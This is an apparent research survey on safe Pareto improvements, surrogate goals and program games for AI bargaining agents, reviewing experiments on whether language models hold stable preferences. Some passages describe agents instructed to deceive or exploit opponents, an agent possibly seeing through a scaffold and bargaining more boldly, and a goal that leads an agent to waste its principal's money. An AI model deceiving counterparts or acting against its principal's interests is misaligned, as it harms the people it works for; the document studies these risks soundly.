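*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* asks whether players who do estimate probabilities would want an SPI. A player who is almost certain of winning may see little reason to use one. The paper's setting is program games in which each player submits a default program together with a rule for improving bad outcomes. The submitted programs first compute what their defaults would do. If the result would be inefficient and both rules specify the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

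In the paper's example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, as they would if each insisted on its own principal's preferred slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. If they have a rule to fall back on slot 3 when they disagree, each principal gets 1.

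The paper proves that a player never gains by refusing to renegotiate, even to keep its bargaining power, if it is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This means that an opponent that doesn't end up renegotiating must respond to the renegotiating program exactly as it would to the default program alone. The player then gets at least as much as it would have got with the default program if the players' renegotiation rules match, and the same amount if they don't.

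The players still have to name the same improvement. To make this easier, the programs can announce sets of acceptable outcomes that may depend on the other program. Under a similar assumption about punishment, each player is always willing to include improvements that bring each player up to the worst payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, this guarantees 1 to each principal. In Chicken, it would guarantee each player at least 1 instead of −9. The paper shows that the guarantee can't be any higher in general.

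This approach requires programs to read each other's source code exactly and recognise the renegotiation procedure in it. The paper leaves weaker forms of source-code access for future work.

### Reasons not to adopt an SPI

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, acknowledges that nothing guarantees the adoption of SPIs. AI systems or the people in charge of them might lock in commitments incompatible with SPIs, or undermine the other side's incentive to agree. For example, two companies might each bind their agents to demand two-thirds of a profit before seeing that the other has done the same. An exception for SPIs would solve this, but only if the companies wrote it in before the commitments took effect.

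A more basic objection is that a principal who expects an SPI may choose a more aggressive agent than it otherwise would. In the dispute over the desert, once a clash is harmless, each parliament prefers a commission that always demands. If both parliaments appoint such a commission, each country receives 1. There is still no war, but a country that would have received 2 now receives 1, so the improvement is no longer safe. Worse, the same commission might later face a country that has not agreed to any SPI and has sent its army.

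Renegotiation creates a similar pressure. Suppose the first assistant insists on slot 1 with probability $r$ and otherwise offers slot 2. Without renegotiation, the second assistant gets $3(1-r)$ on average from insisting on slot 2 and $r$ from accepting slot 1, so it accepts if $r$ is above 3/4. If every mismatch leads to slot 3, it gets $3 - 2r$ on average from insisting and 1 from accepting, so it never has a reason to accept. A first assistant with a reputation for insisting therefore gets 3 without renegotiation but only 1 with it. The theorem about renegotiation doesn't rule this out, because it compares a player's options under fixed beliefs about its opponent and doesn't cover how everyone's default programs might change once renegotiation becomes common.

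The commitment could plausibly cover this too in a single negotiation with an agent that already exists. The principal can promise to use the agent that it would have used anyway, and an agent whose reward follows the altered payoffs has no reason to obey a private request to be tougher. Such a commitment is much less plausible over several years, because companies retrain their agents in that time and those with the toughest agents may win business from the rest.

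Token games in which the principals bear the token payoffs themselves largely avoid the problem. In the Chicken example, each principal actually loses something in a clash, and the gains and losses from daring keep the same proportions, so a principal choosing how aggressive its agent should be faces the same trade-off as before.

Surrogate goals face a further difficulty when the sides have private information, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains. The extortionist may know better than the company how hard each threat would be to carry out. If threatening the decoy file is less attractive than the company thought, the extortionist will still threaten the real records. If it is more attractive, the company may receive threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

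Disagreement over which SPI to choose may be less of an obstacle. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever SPI the other side proposes, as long as it can't be safely improved further. In many conflicts, every such SPI removes the worst outcome, so even the one a player likes least is worth having.

Sometimes, though, players could do better without insisting on safety. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the default outcomes are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the players could agree on (3, 3) instead. If both players think the defaults are equally likely, each expects an average of 2, so they should make the agreement. No SPI can match it, because an SPI must not leave a player who would have got 4 with less.

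### Readable minds or enforceable promises

The variants differ in what the other side has to be able to check.

| Variant | What the other side must be able to check |
|---|---|
| **Altered delegate preferences** | What the delegate is really trying to achieve |
| **Disarmament** | Which actions the players took |
| **Token game** | The announcements, the resulting actions and any random draw |
| **Token game with payments or an outside bettor** | The same, and whether the payments arrived |
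| **Default-conditional commitment** | What each player would have done without the agreement |
| **Renegotiating programs** | The full source code, including the default program |

Disarmament and token games need only enforceable promises. The other methods depend on what an agent wants or would have done, which no one can learn from a company's contract. Interpretability might one day provide that information for language models, but the manufacturer and the supplier could use a token game without it. Their agents would exchange announcements, and ordinary code would carry out the promised actions and payments.

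Even then, no court could check the correspondence assumption, because companies that play the token game never play the original. If their agents clash, neither company can tell from the result whether the agents would also have clashed in the original or whether the milder stakes made them careless. The companies could only estimate this beforehand, by having copies of the agents play both versions many times.

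## Whether language models have stable preferences

Suppose the companies run this trial and copies of an agent dare in 20% of plays of both Chicken and the token game. The correspondence assumption then holds for that agent, although nobody can predict any single play. If the copies instead dare in 5% of plays of Chicken and 60% of plays of the token game, the assumption fails, and two such agents average about 2.97 each in Chicken but only 1.84 in the token game. The danger is therefore that an agent's choices depend on how someone presents the game, not that they are random.

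### What a fixed utility would be

An agent's utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent chooses the available outcome with the highest number. A language model has a fixed utility function only if the same numbers predict its choices when someone rewords the question, swaps the order of the options, adds other text to the context, samples a second answer or asks again a month later.

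No language model is that regular, so researchers usually fit a model that allows for noise. In a Thurstonian model, the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, researchers divide the gap between the means by the standard deviation of the difference:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

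The agent chooses $x$ with the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 1/2, the agent chooses the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time. Its answers vary even though the means and variances stay the same.

Noise of this kind can't represent preferences that depend on wording. Suppose an agent chooses $x$ over $y$ 84% of the time when the question describes a business deal, and 16% of the time when it describes a favour between friends. The agent looks indifferent if we average over both wordings, although it has a clear preference under each. An opponent that can pick the wording would do much better than it would against an indifferent agent.

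### The case for coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that language models have coherent preferences, which become more coherent as models grow. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, sampled several answers, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the results.

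One test measured how often preferences formed cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results, as an expected-utility maximiser would. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

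Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with new phrasings and with different labels for the options. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these versions. This is good evidence that the rankings are more than noise, but weaker evidence that close choices, which make up most of bargaining, are stable. The study's outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid impact, and utilities over such a range can correlate strongly even if many close choices flip.

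Even capable models sometimes chose the same letter after the two options were swapped. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In support, they found that the fitted utilities predicted other choices better when they treated such answers as a 50–50 split.

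That reading works for a survey, but in a game the habit of answering "A" when indifferent can decide the result. In Chicken, a player is indifferent when the other dares one time in six. If "A" stood for daring, two indifferent agents with this habit would crash every time. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar bias in repeated games. Changing the labels barely affected the models' estimates of the opponent's strategy, but their choices still leaned towards the letter A, even when it was no longer listed first. Isomorphic games can have different labels, so this bias alone violates the correspondence assumption.

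Forced choices can also make models look more decided than they are. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. But "it depends" differs from indifference, because a model that says this may have a firm preference once it knows more about the situation, and a game's description supplies such details.

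### Improvements that make an outcome less attractive

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the harder test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each. This gave seven-step ladders, which people and another model checked. They then had models choose between every step and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version, so it should never choose the ladder's outcome less often as the outcome improves.

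In 59.5% of comparisons between a ladder and an alternative across 16 model configurations, models never chose the ladder's outcome less often as it improved. Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning reached 58.6%. Yet when models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. Models could therefore recognise an improvement but still choose the improved outcome less often against a third option.

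The test is severe, since one small dip counts as a failure. The lowest pass rate was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 with only its initial training, although a curve that never falls fitted its choices almost perfectly. Across all configurations, such curves explained about 93% of the variation. Ajayi and colleagues doubt that noise explains the dips, because the models mostly gave the same answer on every trial and the dips were concentrated in certain subjects. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the time on questions about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. A principal could therefore expect an agent to tell a good deal from a bad one, but not to rank similar deals consistently.

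These results don't support the claim that coherence grows with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. But developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models gave different answers to surveys when only the direction of the answer scale or the format of the response changed. Findings differ on how much format matters. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which answers looked nearly random after corrections for order and labels, and another in which models were fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions.

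Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, studied how models choose among numbers, baby names and fictional cities when there is no right answer. They found strong, reproducible preferences, but seemingly unimportant changes to the question could alter them radically. A preference can therefore be stable across repeated samples and still depend on wording. In a negotiation, this is worse than random variation, because an opponent that finds a favourable wording can use it every time.

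### The same game in a different story

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, measure how much a model's play changes when the story changes but the actions and payoffs don't. They ran no models themselves, but estimated their figures from the charts of an earlier study by Lorè and Heydari, whose models are now old. In a version of Chicken, GPT-4 never cooperated when the story was a meeting between chief executives, but cooperated 99% of the time when it was a conversation between friends.

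If those rates held for the Chicken used here, two GPT-4 agents would get −9 each as executives and almost 3 each as friends. A token game necessarily has a different story, because it involves announcements and promises about what will follow from them. If the agents treated Chicken as a matter between friends and the token game as a business meeting, their payoffs would fall from almost 3 each to −2 each.

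GPT-3.5 changed less between the two stories, cooperating 13% of the time as an executive and 34% as a friend. This doesn't make it a better player, since, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out, a model can be consistent because its choices don't depend on the game at all.

One remedy would be to show the model only the payoffs, without the story, but this changes how models play. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios. Averaged over 14 models, choices that fitted a Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken became 7.7 percentage points more common, and choices that maximised the total payoff became 10.6 points less common. In 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with no story, the models chose the equilibrium action about 91% of the time.

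A scaffold that reduces every game to numbers may make an agent more consistent but also more selfish. If the agent would have seen the game's full verbal description without the agreement, the numbers-only token game might be worse for its principal than the original game. The guarantee that no principal ends up worse off would then cover only those who would have used the same scaffold anyway.

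### The same game with different numbers

Under the correspondence assumption, multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number also shouldn't change how the game is played. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs were penalties in a story about a criminal interrogation. Each of five models played 200 games against itself at each of ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original penalties, with the games divided among five languages. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of cooperation across the ten scales.

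| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% |

Han and colleagues shuffled the scales among the games 2,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce between the highest and lowest of the ten rates. Differences as large as the observed ones were very rare for every model.

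A model with coherent preferences could still change its choices in this way. Suppose an agent values cooperating for its own sake at 2 points, whatever the stakes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating means giving up 1 point, so the agent cooperates. If the payoffs are multiplied by ten, cooperating means giving up 10 points, so the same agent defects. Its preferences are stable, but it violates the correspondence assumption because the stated payoffs leave out the value it places on cooperating. This might explain why Qwen became slightly less cooperative at higher stakes, but it can't explain why Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger.

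When Kundu and colleagues multiplied the payoffs of their Prisoner's Dilemma by 3 and by 10, however, the models' decisions stayed qualitatively the same. When they instead increased what cooperation gave the other player, the models began to cooperate at lower similarity scores, as one would expect from the incentives.

The two results may be compatible. Han and colleagues saw the largest changes at the low end, where many penalties were fractions, and no consistent pattern when penalties grew beyond the original scale. Models may handle familiar whole numbers well and small decimals badly, though the experiment couldn't separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of how it is written. The payoffs of the Chicken token game (−2, 3, 4 and 5) include no fractions. However, they were produced by halving each original payoff and then adding 2.5, and neither experiment tested the effect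 of adding a constant to every payoff.

Training can reduce these errors. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on small games barely changed their play when the experimenters reordered the actions or rescaled and shifted the payoffs (deviations stayed below 0.06 on the paper's measures). The experimenters also expanded games from three actions per player to twelve by adding actions that repeated elimination of dominated actions would remove. Models trained on worked solutions still played well in about 95% of cases, which gives some support to the dominance assumption. The games were presented as bare tables of numbers, so the results don't show that such training would protect a model from a misleading story.

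### Changing preferences through prompts and training

A single line in the prompt can change much of a model's apparent preferences without changing its weights. When Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician, its fitted utilities depended on which politician they named. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump.

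Unrelated text affects a model's preferences much less. Mazeika and colleagues also asked their questions at ten points in a long record of software work, and the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes hardly changed. This suggests that an agent's preferences should stay stable even if it reads a lot during a negotiation, as long as none of the text tells it to act as someone else.

Instructions about character can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Han and colleagues told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini responded as expected, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish, Qwen by 68 percentage points. Han and colleagues don't know why. A principal who writes "be cooperative" in a prompt would have to test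 how the model responds to it at the stakes the agent will face.

Training changes preferences more permanently. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 comparisons answered by a simulated citizens' assembly. They report that this reduced its political bias, including in scenarios that weren't in the training data. A supplier could use similar training to give its agent the preferences an agreement requires, but further training could remove them just as easily.

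### Treating burnt money as harm

Surrogate goals require an agent to acquire a new preference that exactly matches an existing one. Suppose a competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a manufacturer unless the manufacturer leaves a local market. The manufacturer could teach its agent to treat the competitor burning $100 just as it treats the competitor spending $100 on hostile advertisements. The competitor can then threaten to burn $100 instead. Carrying out this threat costs the competitor the same amount, and the threat should work equally often, but if the agent refuses and the competitor follows through, the manufacturer loses nothing.

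The agent has to give in to threats to burn money about as often as it gives in to threats to advertise, neither much less nor much more. Suppose the manufacturer's departure is worth $300 to the competitor, a failed threat costs the competitor $100, and the agent gives in to 40% of threats to advertise. Such a threat earns the competitor an average of $0.4 \times 300 - 0.6 \times 100 = 60$ dollars. If the agent gave in to only 30% of threats to burn money, these would earn just $20, and the competitor would go on threatening to advertise. If it gave in to 50%, they would earn $100, so the competitor would switch to them, but the manufacturer would leave the market more often than before.

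In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to produce this match in language models. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount.

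The researchers had some difficulty getting models to respond sensibly to ordinary threats. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made their responses trivial to match. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect that threats in the training data nearly always involve something the target cares about, even when they look pointless. They added instructions to make the models' responses more varied and to discourage them from giving in to pointless threats. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can copy a given pattern of responses, and that pattern depends partly on the prompt.

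They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** A prompt explains surrogate goals, tells the model to adopt one, and gives examples of which threats count.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to respond to a threat to burn money as it responds to the corresponding ordinary threat.
- **A three-step scaffold.** One call to the model decides whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a second call rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat. A third call, which sees only the rewritten text, decides whether to give in.
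- **The scaffold with trained translation.** This is the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

The scaffold uses separate calls because a model that knows the threat is only to burn money might be less inclined to give in. The third call doesn't mention surrogate goals or burnt money, so if the first two steps work perfectly, the model has to respond as it would to the ordinary threat.

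Oesterheld and colleagues measured the match by sampling 20 responses per scenario and estimating the squared difference between the two probabilities of giving in. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, followed closely by the scaffold, and both did far better than the simple prompt. The ranking was the same across the language models tested, although GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results for its scaffold.

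The success of fine-tuning is surprising because in two of its three main variants the training answers never mentioned burnt money. The researchers paired a threat to burn money with reasoning written for an ordinary threat, and the model still learned the right behaviour. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

### Side effects of the new goal

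An agent that hates to see money burn could misbehave when nobody is threatening it, for example by spending its principal's money on a campaign against an artist who burns banknotes to protest capitalism. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could prevent money from burning but faced no threat. Some were meant to be tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house with money inside.

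With the scaffold, the probability of acting to save the money changed by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the model could reason first, and by more than 10 when it couldn't. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. The scaffold does well here because a text that fails the first check goes to the model unaltered, as it would without a surrogate goal.

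Under the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard tests of general ability, apparently because it refused to answer more often, while GPT-4 was unaffected. Fine-tuning and the scaffold had little or no effect on scores in these tests.

The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to the Claude 3 generation, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024. Newer models might follow the simple prompt much better and notice more readily that a translated threat doesn't fit the rest of the story. Every scenario was a single decision about whether to give in. In a real dispute, the manufacturer could answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones of its own, but it has no obvious equivalent response when the competitor burns money. A threat might also draw in a third company that burning money would not affect.

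The experiment also didn't include a competitor choosing which threat to make. Even a perfect surrogate goal leaves the competitor indifferent between the two threats, so it may still choose the harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest also making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. With the figures used above, each percentage point is worth $4 to the competitor, so a margin of a few points could outweigh a small error in the match. But a competitor that doesn't know about the surrogate goal, or ignores it, would face a tougher agent and might carry out more of its harmful threats.

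### Stable behaviour without stable preferences

In the scaffold's third step, the model responds to an ordinary threat and the surrounding code applies its answer to the threat to burn money, so the model needs no new preference. The system treats the two threats alike even if the model has no utility function, contradicts itself from one subject to the next, or gives in more readily to polite threats. These quirks carry over to the threat to burn money, as they should, because a safe Pareto improvement has to preserve how the agent would have played, whatever the reason.

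The same approach could work for a token game. The scaffold could describe the original Chicken to the model, with its payoff of −9 for a clash, and use the model's answer as the announcement in the token game. The agent would then dare equally often in both games by construction, however sensitive the model was to stories or numbers. The model itself would not need to treat isomorphic games alike, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume players do, because it would see only one of the two.

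The approach moves the problem of wording into the translation. If the translator turns an aggressive threat into a mild one, a model that is sensitive to tone will respond differently than it would have by default. In the token game the translation is easy because the original game is already written down. For threats in ordinary language, somebody has to judge what the competitor would have written if it had threatened the manufacturer directly.

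The model must also not learn the real situation. An agent that reads its principal's email might discover that the supposed clash is only an announcement, or that the competitor has threatened only a bonfire. It could then answer as boldly as if it had read the real terms. The scaffold can limit this by controlling what the third call receives, but the agent may need some of the same emails or other documents to negotiate well.

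Finally, the competitor has to believe in the surrogate goal, and the experiment did not test whether it would. A few observed responses are weak evidence. An agent that gives in to 40% of threats will refuse three in a row more than a fifth of the time, so three refusals would reveal little about whether it takes threats to burn money seriously. The competitor would learn more from the scaffold's code, which shows where the text of a threat goes and what happens to the answer. It could not learn this from fine-tuned weights, even if they produced slightly better matches.

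## Letting language models play through readable code

The surrogate-goal scaffold leaves the decision to an opaque model and surrounds it with code that a competitor can read. In another proposal, each side's model writes a short program, the two sides exchange programs, and the programs, not the models, then play the game. The models' weights are still opaque, but this matters less because each side can read the program that will make the other's decisions.

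Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that training models to be kind can't replace this kind of arrangement. An agent that controls somebody's bank account shouldn't give money away, and one that negotiates contracts shouldn't compromise when it could get a better deal. Cooperation between such agents has to benefit both principals, and exchanging code is one way to achieve this.

### One round, step by step

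Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier face the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, and each has a language model write its program.

1. Each company gives its model the rules, the payoffs and an objective, and the model writes a program. The company can test the program, edit it or ask for another.
2. Both companies fix their programs and then exchange them. Neither should see the other's program before fixing its own, because it could then write a program to exploit it. They can prevent this by exchanging fingerprints of the files before the files themselves.
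3. Each program receives the other's text as input and examines it.
4. Each program outputs an action, and the companies receive the payoffs. The models have no further say.

A model might, for example, submit the grounded FairBot, which needs only four lines:

```
def play(my_code, their_code):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return "cooperate"
    return simulate(their_code, my_code)
```

The last line runs the other program with this one as its opponent and returns the same result. Unlike with a language-model agent, the other program can be reproduced from its text alone, and the 5% chance of cooperating outright is visible in the code.

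In step 3, the program itself reads the other program. It can compare texts, search for words or run the other program, but it doesn't understand code the way a language model does. Experiments with language models differ in who reads the opponent's strategy and when, so not all of them test program equilibrium.

### A tournament before language models

The *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, which a member of the online forum LessWrong announced in 2013, let people submit programs that received each other's code. The announcement included a sample entry that first runs the opponent against a particular program that always cooperates. If the opponent cooperates in that test, the sample entry cooperates with it. Two copies of the sample entry therefore cooperate with each other. But an opponent could recognise the test program, cooperate with it and defect against everyone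 else.

The tournament had 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, and the winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate. Glass (2026) concludes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the other entrants' attempts to analyse code failed thoroughly. That may be too strong, because about a fifth of the entries chose at random, and reading a program doesn't reveal its future random draws. The top scores were 39, 38 and 36, and two entries that both cooperated half the time finished two points apart, so luck affected the order at the top.

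### How well language models read strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models read code better than this. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library, averaging 76 lines each. A model reads one strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers checked each prediction by running the strategy.

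Names and comments can reveal a strategy, so the models were also tested on two altered versions of the code. The masked version had no comments and used meaningless names for the strategies. The obfuscated version also replaced nearly all other names. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code, 88.0% on the masked code and 84.2% on the obfuscated code. It therefore seems to have followed the logic of the programs, though it may have seen some of these well-known strategies in training.

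Models without built-in reasoning did much better when prompted to reason first. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code rose from 40.2%, worse than a coin toss, to 79.7%.

Models were less accurate on the 85 strategies that use random numbers. Part of this error may be unavoidable. A program that cooperates with probability 0.95 in each round cooperates in all ten rounds with probability of about 0.60. If the correct answer depends on a single run, even a perfect reader would be wrong about this program about 40% of the time. Asking the model for the probability itself, which is often written in the code, would be more useful for a program game.

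An accuracy of 84.2% would be more than enough for conditional cooperation. If the errors fell equally on cooperative and uncooperative programs, the detection rate $d$ would be 0.842 and the false-alarm rate $f$ would be 0.158. The earlier condition, $3(d-f) \ge 1-f$, would then hold, with 2.05 on the left and 0.84 on the right. Each player would average about 1.68, compared with 2 under full cooperation.

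But SPARC's questions are about how a program responds to an opponent that always cooperates, while the manufacturer needs to know how it responds to the manufacturer's own program. SPARC's strategies also come from a library whose contributors had no reason to mislead a reader.

### Games between models that write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, play against each other through programs. In each of ten rounds, both models described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program. The two programs played ten moves of the base game, and the models could write new programs for the next round. Each pairing had ten such runs.

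The two base games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

The models had one of three objectives. Payoff maximisers tried only to get the highest score. Cooperative agents also tried to maximise their score, but without deceiving or exploiting the opponent. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever this helped them.

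All three types of agent did best against cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to the other two. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints much, according to GPT-4o's classification of the programs, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

When a model wrote its program, it could see the opponent's program from the previous round but not the current one. Only its program received the opponent's current code, at run time, so a short Python function had to analyze that code instead of the more capable model. A program could still have used the current code, for example by comparing it with its own, but programs used their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards.

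In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over the rounds and settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only the opponent's past moves. So much of the cooperation probably came from playing ten moves in a row, as in ordinary repeated games. A single-move base game would better test what readable code adds.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which agents with above-average payoffs became more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents and a population of only deceptive agents were both stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria, which is generous because the simulation compared only three objectives. In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by submitting any other program.

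A smaller experiment tested cooperation without the exact match that CliqueBot needs. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. The two programs then played each other for 20 moves. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After both had cooperated, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases.

This looks like a less brittle CliqueBot, but the prompt also recommended cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat if the code was hard to judge. Two tit-for-tat programs that never looked at each other's code would have cooperated on every move. The checks the prompt suggested for judging code, such as counting how often words like "cooperate" and "defect" appear, would also be easy to fool.

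### Programs written against a known opponent

Lin and colleagues proposed exchanging code to get around the representational bottleneck between neural networks. In their method, programmatic iterated best response, two agents take turns. On its turn, an agent gives o4-mini the other agent's program and asks for the best program to play in reply. The agent then runs that program and sends any error messages and the results of play back to the model, which revises its reply.

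The finished program never reads the opponent's code and depends on it only because the model read it beforehand. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this would lead to defection, because the opponent's program wouldn't react to a change in the agent's program.

Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only games in which both agents want the same outcome. In one game, each agent gets 11 if both choose their first action, but each loses 30 if one of them chooses the second action instead. The programs quickly found the best outcome in all three games of this type.

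Lin and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which two agents had to move around a grid and pick up each piece of food together. The results fluctuated and later got worse, so the method returned the best pair of programs it had found. They acknowledge that the method is not yet stable.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The procedure starts with a collection of programs and calculates an equilibrium mixture of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes a program to beat that mixture, and the new program joins the collection. The researchers repeated this 20 times for rock-paper-scissors, with 1,000 throws per match, and for a small version of poker.

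The rock-paper-scissors programs played against 43 programs that people had written for competitions. Each method's score was its average result minus its worst loss. The best version of the method that produced these programs scored 122.1, close to the 126.0 of a language model that chose every throw itself. That model had to run 1,000 times per match, while the finished programs ran without a model. Networks trained by reinforcement learning within the same kind of procedure scored −532.1.

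The best single program combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next throw. It weights each by the fifth power of its score, so a predictor that scores 10% higher counts 61% more. A person can read the code and explain how it works, but would have to run it to know its next throw. The best poker program is easier to anticipate. It estimates how often the opponent folds and uses this to calculate whether a raise is worthwhile, so it will bluff constantly against an opponent who always folds and stop bluffing against one who never folds.

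Hennes and colleagues also compared two ways of telling Gemini about its opponents. When it had to write its program in one attempt, it scored higher with plain-language summaries (63.5) than with source code (−54.3, with large differences between runs). When it could revise the program after seeing test results, it scored higher with source code (122.1) than with summaries (67.7). Models may therefore benefit more from source code when they can also test their programs against it. Because these games are zero-sum, the experiment can't show whether such programs would cooperate.

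### Strategies in ordinary language

Glass argues that a program contributes almost nothing if it sends its opponent's code to a language model and acts on the answer. In his Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each strategy is instead a short text that a language model interprets.

One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with the recipient or takes everything. The dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's text. Each pair of strategies plays twice, swapping roles. Glass values an amount $v$ at $\ln(1+v)$, so each additional unit is worth less than the last. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. The two games together form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating raises the other player's payoff by about five times as much as it lowers one's own, compared with three times in the version used here.

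Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted nine strategies with a combined length of about 500 words. Mirror, which shares with a recipient if and only if the recipient would share with it, scored highest at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4, the two lowest results.

Two of the conditional strategies took from each other although both reward cooperation and punish selfishness. The Cooperation coalition does not share with strategies that it classifies as too generous to selfish players. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat a player that always shares. Each strategy reads the other correctly and finds that the other breaks its rule, so even perfect transparency would not resolve the conflict.

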